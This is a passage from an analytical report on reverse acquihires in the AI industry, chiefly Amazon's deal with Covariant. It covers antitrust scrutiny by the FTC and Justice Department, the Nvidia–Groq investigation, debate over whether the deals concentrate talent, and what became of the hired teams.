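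On 4 February 2026, Warren, Wyden and Richard Blumenthal urged the FTC and the Justice Department to examine these deals closely and to "block or reverse" any that broke the law. They discussed Scale AI, Windsurf and Groq at length and revisited Inflection, Adept and Character.AI. Covariant was the only one of the four 2024 deals they did not mention, although a whistleblower had given the authorities an inside account of it. Covariant was a smaller company in a less prominent field, which may be the whole reason. Eight days after the letter, Gail Slater, the Justice Department's antitrust chief and one of its two addressees, announced that she was leaving.

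### Possible changes to the rules

The FTC and the Justice Department asked for public comment on the HSR rules in March 2026. They raised reverse acquihires because they had seen more unreported deals with the practical effect of "eliminating a market participant", according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FTC and DOJ Launch Joint Public Inquiry Into HSR Act Premerger Notification* (2026). Comments were due by late May, and no proposed rule on these deals appears to have followed.

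Any new rule would have to survive a challenge in court. On 12 February 2026, a federal court in Texas threw out the longer HSR filing form that the FTC had introduced a year earlier. According to Goodwin, the court held that the agency had exceeded its authority and had not adequately justified the new demands. That case was about the information companies must submit when they file. Requiring filings for deals that FTC staff have long treated as exempt would be a bigger step, and companies would probably challenge it on similar grounds.

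Colorado and Washington now require companies that file a premerger notice under the federal HSR Act to also file with the state. The state requirement therefore does not apply to a reverse acquihire that needs no federal filing.

In an interview with MLex (2026), published on 18 June, Ferguson said the FTC had become better at finding these deals before they close, when staff can still ask for information and decide whether a deal resembles a merger. He acknowledged that undoing a completed deal can be difficult. He also told companies that they no longer needed to structure deals this way: "You get a fair shake at the commission." He was still studying whether the FTC's existing powers were sufficient, and said that the continued growth of the deals "fills me with some alarm".

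He was more cautious about "killer acquisitions", in which a dominant firm buys a smaller one to shut it down. He said competition among developers of language models is so intense that a buyer is more likely to want the technology for its own products. He would act if documents showed that a firm meant to eliminate a competitive threat. Press summaries of the documents behind the Covariant complaint do not obviously show that Amazon wanted to eliminate a competitor.

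### The investigation of Nvidia and Groq

Warren and Blumenthal (2026) also wrote to Nvidia on 19 March 2026 to ask for the terms of the Groq deal, which they said appeared to be structured to evade antitrust scrutiny.

By then the Justice Department had probably been investigating for some time. On 9 September 2026 the New York Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the department had opened an investigation shortly after the December announcement and had sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. A formal demand goes further than the FTC's informal questions about Adept. The public learned of the investigation only about nine months after the deal, so the lack of news about Covariant is only weak evidence that the authorities have dropped the complaint.

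Nvidia's spokesperson called Groq's story an example of "the American system working as designed". Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that this defends the deal's outcome without answering whether Nvidia chose the structure to avoid review. Stanciuc also expected a case to be difficult, because a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control of a company. Goodwin had similarly inferred in the summer, from the lack of US enforcement action, that the authorities may think they need evidence of deliberate avoidance to win under the existing rules.

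According to Reuters, the department might fine Nvidia but would probably not require it to undo the deal. At the maximum daily penalty, fines for a failure to file that began on the day of the announcement would have reached about $18 million by early December 2026. That is roughly 0.1% of the deal's price, a far smaller share than in Covariant's case.

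## Whether the deals concentrate AI talent and capability

Whether or not Amazon should have reported the Covariant deal, critics worry about its effects and those of similar deals. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Few people can build leading AI systems.
2. The deals move these people to firms that already have the computing power to train large models and the products to distribute them.
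3. The startup loses its research team and stops competing to build new models.
4. The startup's customers, and the market as a whole, lose an independent supplier.

### Why large firms want the people

In the July 2024 letter that Senator Wyden's office published, three senators described the AI industry as layers that depend on each other. The bottom layer is hardware, where experts believed Nvidia had 90% of the market for chips that train large models. Above that is cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 70% of the market. The top layer is companies that train models and build applications. At the end of 2023, its three best-funded startups were OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, and each had Amazon, Google or Microsoft as a main investor.

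Kazimirov explains why this would lead to hiring deals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already had plenty of data and computing power, while a startup had to raise money to rent computing power, often from one of them. But the three companies lacked spare engineers, and hiring a startup's team let them staff AI work without moving their own people and slowing down other products.

The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025) covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, which the FTC says involved more than $20 billion of investment. It examines investments and cloud contracts, not hiring deals, and does not assess whether anyone broke the law. Staff named access to engineering talent and computing resources as areas to watch, because the partnerships could affect what is left for other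 developers. They also warned that the contracts could make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to change cloud provider, and that the cloud companies could see their partners' sensitive business information.

According to Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, one party to the partnerships believed that only a few developers could surpass the best models of the time. This belief supports the critics' first point, although it is one company's opinion. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chair the same month, called the FTC's study "notably narrow in scope" in a separate statement and cautioned against relying heavily on it.

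The partnerships probably matter more for concentration than the hiring deals of 2024. The reported payments for Inflection, Character.AI and Covariant total about $3.7 billion, less than a fifth of the investment in the partnerships. Investing in Anthropic also gives Amazon a stake in a leading developer, whether or not Amazon's own researchers succeed.

### Hiring people to keep them from competitors

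A large firm might also hire a team mainly to keep it from a competitor. *Startup Acquisitions* (2023), a theoretical paper, models two competing firms that could each buy a startup from an unrelated market. Suppose the startup's team costs $100 million but is worth only $80 million to either firm, so hiring it means losing $20 million. If each firm expects the other to hire the team otherwise, and would lose $50 million if that happened, each is better off hiring the team itself. The team then ends up at a firm that can't use it well enough to justify the cost.

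FTC officials have raised the same concern, which WilmerHale quotes as "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor". The model shows that such hoarding can be rational, but not how often it happens. Hoarding does not seem to describe the Covariant deal well, because Amazon gave Abbeel one of its most important AI projects.

### Whether the startups stopped competing

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all set out to build foundation models but gave this up after their deals. Meanwhile, Amazon released its Nova family of foundation models in December 2024, and Google made Noam Shazeer of Character.AI a technical leader of its Gemini models. Kazimirov calls this "entry by displacement", meaning that large firms expanded into the market with people from the startups that left it.

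Kazimirov considers Google's deal the most likely of the three to have harmed competition, because Google already competed with Character.AI and paid its investors a modest premium. Kazimirov ranks Microsoft's deal second and Amazon's deal with Adept last, reasoning that Amazon had not released a foundation model before. Amazon had in fact offered its own Titan models since 2023, though they were never among the leaders. Kazimirov also concedes that the evidence is ambiguous in all three cases, since the founders may simply have seen that they were falling behind.

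The Inflection deal shows that a deal's effect on concentration depends heavily on how strong a competitor the startup was. The senators wrote that the deal had "effectively eliminated a major competitor to OpenAI", but the CMA cleared it because it found Inflection to be a weak competitor. Inflection had raised a great deal of money, but funding alone does not show that its product threatened OpenAI.

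Covariant looks more like Adept than like Character.AI on this scale. Amazon built robots for its own warehouses, so Covariant was more a possible supplier to Amazon than a competitor. Any harm is more likely to fall on other companies that needed Covariant's software.

### Whether Amazon's competitors lost a supplier

Covariant said it would keep serving Otto Group, Radial and its other customers, but its product may stop improving. If Covariant cannot build a good successor to RFM-1, Otto Group will have to make do with ageing software or find another supplier, while Amazon can keep developing the same technology with the people who invented it. The alleged penalties on further sales would make this worse, because Covariant would have less income to pay for research. It is unclear how Covariant's business is doing now. The most useful evidence would be whether its large customers have renewed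 their contracts and whether it has released a substantially better model since August 2024.

Covariant trained RFM-1 partly on data from robots working in warehouses, so Amazon's licence probably gave it models that had learned from other companies' operations, perhaps including those of some competitors. This does not mean that Amazon saw any customer's records, but a retailer that let Covariant collect data in its warehouse may not have expected Amazon to benefit.

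Scale AI lost customers after Meta took a stake in it in 2025. A company that prepares training data can learn a lot about what its customers are working on, so developers competing with Meta had an obvious reason to leave. Scale AI suffered most, at least if its customers could find the same service elsewhere. Covariant's customers have less reason to leave, since Amazon did not buy shares in the company. But leaving might be harder for them, because they would have to replace software that runs machines in their warehouses.

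### Other developers of general robot models

Covariant's customers would have less to fear if other companies could build similar models, and several have. *π0.5*, by Black, Brown and colleagues, describes a model from the robotics startup Physical Intelligence that controls robots in homes it has not seen before. The paper has 35 authors, close to the roughly 40 people Amazon probably hired from Covariant. Generalist AI has also built a general robot model, *GEN-1*, which it says can begin to master simple tasks. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes a model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi that can follow new instructions in unfamiliar places.

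These models also suggest that Covariant's warehouse data was less of an advantage than it once seemed. Xiaomi trained its model on more than 100,000 hours of movements it recorded with handheld devices. Generalist AI says it avoided the huge datasets from remote-controlled robots that earlier models needed.

So the critics' first point seems weaker for robotics than for the largest language models. Amazon hired one strong team, and other companies went on building general robot models. But a robot that tidies a kitchen is not a ready substitute for one that picks thousands of different products an hour with very few mistakes. A warehouse operator also needs someone to install the system and repair it at short notice. Those companies are evidence that Amazon has not cornered robotics research, but weaker evidence that Otto Group could replace Covariant quickly.

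### The case for the deals

According to ProMarket, people in the AI industry see these deals as ordinary competition for staff. Competition on the Merits also attributes the deals to intense competition between large firms for scarce talent. On this view, if Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all bid for the same researchers, pay goes up and no single firm can easily hire them all.

Any concentration of talent may be temporary, because researchers can resign and start other companies. Analysis Group's *Acquihires in the Technology Sector* cites research showing that employees who arrive through acquihires leave at a higher rate than other workers. Ryan Quillian, a former FTC lawyer, said on a panel summarised by Cornerstone Research that challenging mass hiring would put the FTC in an "awkward position", because the agency also wants workers to be able to change jobs.

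Some startups may have had no good alternative to a deal. Adept said when it announced its deal that continuing to build its own models would have meant devoting a lot of attention to fundraising, and Character.AI also pointed to the cost of training. If a startup is about to stop developing models, a deal that moves its researchers to a firm with more computing power may increase the number of good models.

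*Acquihires and Other Antitrust Ghost Stories*, a March 2026 article in Truth on the Market, compares the concern about acquihires with the earlier debate about killer acquisitions. Researchers had found evidence of killer acquisitions among drug companies but only limited evidence in digital markets, and regulators still became suspicious of large technology purchases. The article accepts that an acquihire can harm competition, but it objects to assuming that such deals are inherently harmful and argues that authorities should examine them under existing merger law.

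There have been only a handful of large reverse acquihires, nearly all since 2024, which is too few for a convincing statistical study. Studies of ordinary acquihires are only a partial guide, because those deals usually leave no separate company behind.

Critics have reasonable replies to some of these arguments. Fridman argues that even if the deals turn out to help competition, regulators should be able to check this before the deals close. The freedom to change jobs is also less reassuring when a whole team moves at once and the buyer pays the startup as part of the deal. A high rate of departures would help competition if people left to start new companies, but much less if they moved from Amazon to Google. And a startup may struggle to pay for training partly because the firms that want its staff also control most of the cloud market. The startup's difficulties are still real, but this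 weakens the claim that it simply failed in the market.

### What happened to the people Amazon hired

Pieter Abbeel's work at Amazon soon went beyond warehouse robots. In December 2024 he and David Luan of Adept announced a new Amazon lab in San Francisco, led by Luan, to work on AI agents. Luan left Amazon in February 2026, about 20 months after the Adept deal, according to *Bezárta alig másfél éves AGI-laborját az Amazon*, a July 2026 report on the lab's closure by the Hungarian outlet PCWPlus. Amazon confirmed job cuts in the wider division in July 2026 but did not say how many people they affected (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*).

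*Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon put Abbeel in charge of frontier model research in December 2025, and that by July 2026 it was winding down most of its Nova models and moving resources to his group. Amazon thus put a robotics researcher in charge of its main effort to build general models within a year and a half of hiring him. This suggests that people with these skills can move between fields, which makes talent somewhat less scarce in any one of them. It also means that robotics has lost at least part of the attention of one of its best-known researchers.

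### Whether Amazon, Microsoft and Google gained leading models

In June 2026, two years after the Adept deal, Amazon's AI chief, Peter DeSantis, said the company's models "haven't been at the frontier" and that he hoped to close the gap within a year (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*).

On 1 December 2026, the group that Abbeel was leading in July released Ergo, a model for software work and other office tasks. In the results Amazon (2026) published, Ergo came first among US open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on all seven coding tests. It scored 74.2% on one of them, DeepSWE, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 71.2% and close to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2%. But it was far behind on most of the harder tests. On Terminal-Bench Science, it scored 21.3%, against 67.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.2% for Fable 5.2.

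Amazon's Ergo is a good model but not a leading one, so the deals have not made Amazon dominant. Amazon released it openly, so other companies can run it on their own hardware and adapt it, which spreads the benefit of the hiring beyond Amazon. But Ergo is not a robot model, so it does not help Covariant's customers.

Microsoft does not appear to have a leading model of its own either. Phi-4, the model Kazimirov mentions from the months after the deal, was small. Google has some of the strongest models, and Shazeer helped lead their development. But Google was building Gemini before it rehired him, and it had many other researchers, so nobody can say how much of its success came from the Character.AI deal.

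These results count against the strongest version of the critics' argument, that hiring a startup's team gives a large firm control of the market. They are weaker evidence on whether competition suffered. Adept gave up its own models, and Amazon later closed the lab it had built around Adept's people. If Adept would otherwise have succeeded, the deal removed a promising competitor without giving Amazon a lead, but if it would have run out of money in 2025, little was lost. The second possibility seems only somewhat more likely, because Adept never had a successful product but investors had recently valued it highly.

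Documents from the time, especially the startups' financial forecasts and any offers from investors, would be more useful than a comparison with startups that stayed independent. That comparison would not settle the matter, because struggling companies are more likely to accept such a deal and would probably have done worse anyway. Covariant's documents could show whether it was able to pay for a successor to RFM-1 when it agreed to Amazon's terms.

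### Whether people will still found and join startups

Most people who join a startup accept lower pay or more risk in return for shares that could become valuable. In an ordinary acquisition, everyone with shares is usually entitled to part of the price, but in a reverse acquihire the buyer and the founders choose who moves to the buyer. Fridman quotes an investor's remark that people now have to work out whether they are on Noah's Ark or the Titanic, and writes that the shares of employees left behind often become worthless.

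Investors have had mixed results. Accel, an early investor in Scale AI, expected about $2.5 billion from Meta's deal, while Adept's investors only got their money back. Unverified accounts suggest that Covariant's investors and ordinary employees both did badly.

Startups may adapt to this without new rules. Kazimirov expects founders who abandon their staff to have trouble recruiting for their next company. He suggests that founders informally agree not to leave for a large firm without a workable plan for everyone else. Employees could also ask for contracts that pay them if the founders leave in such a deal, although a founder with several good candidates may not need to agree.

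Blocking these deals could also discourage investment, since investors are more willing to back a risky company if they can recover some of their money when it struggles. FTC commissioner Mark Meador responded to this argument in March 2026, according to MLex (2026). He said that when a sale to a dominant firm is the most likely and most lucrative outcome, investors fund ideas that suit such firms, and fewer startups try to replace them. He saw less risk in stock market listings and in sales to companies that do not lead the market.

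The effect on incentives depends on what would have happened without the deal. If Amazon would have bought all of Covariant, the deal's structure may have cost ordinary employees a share of the price. If Covariant would have run out of money, even a small payment was better than nothing, and the employees who stayed at least kept their jobs for a while.
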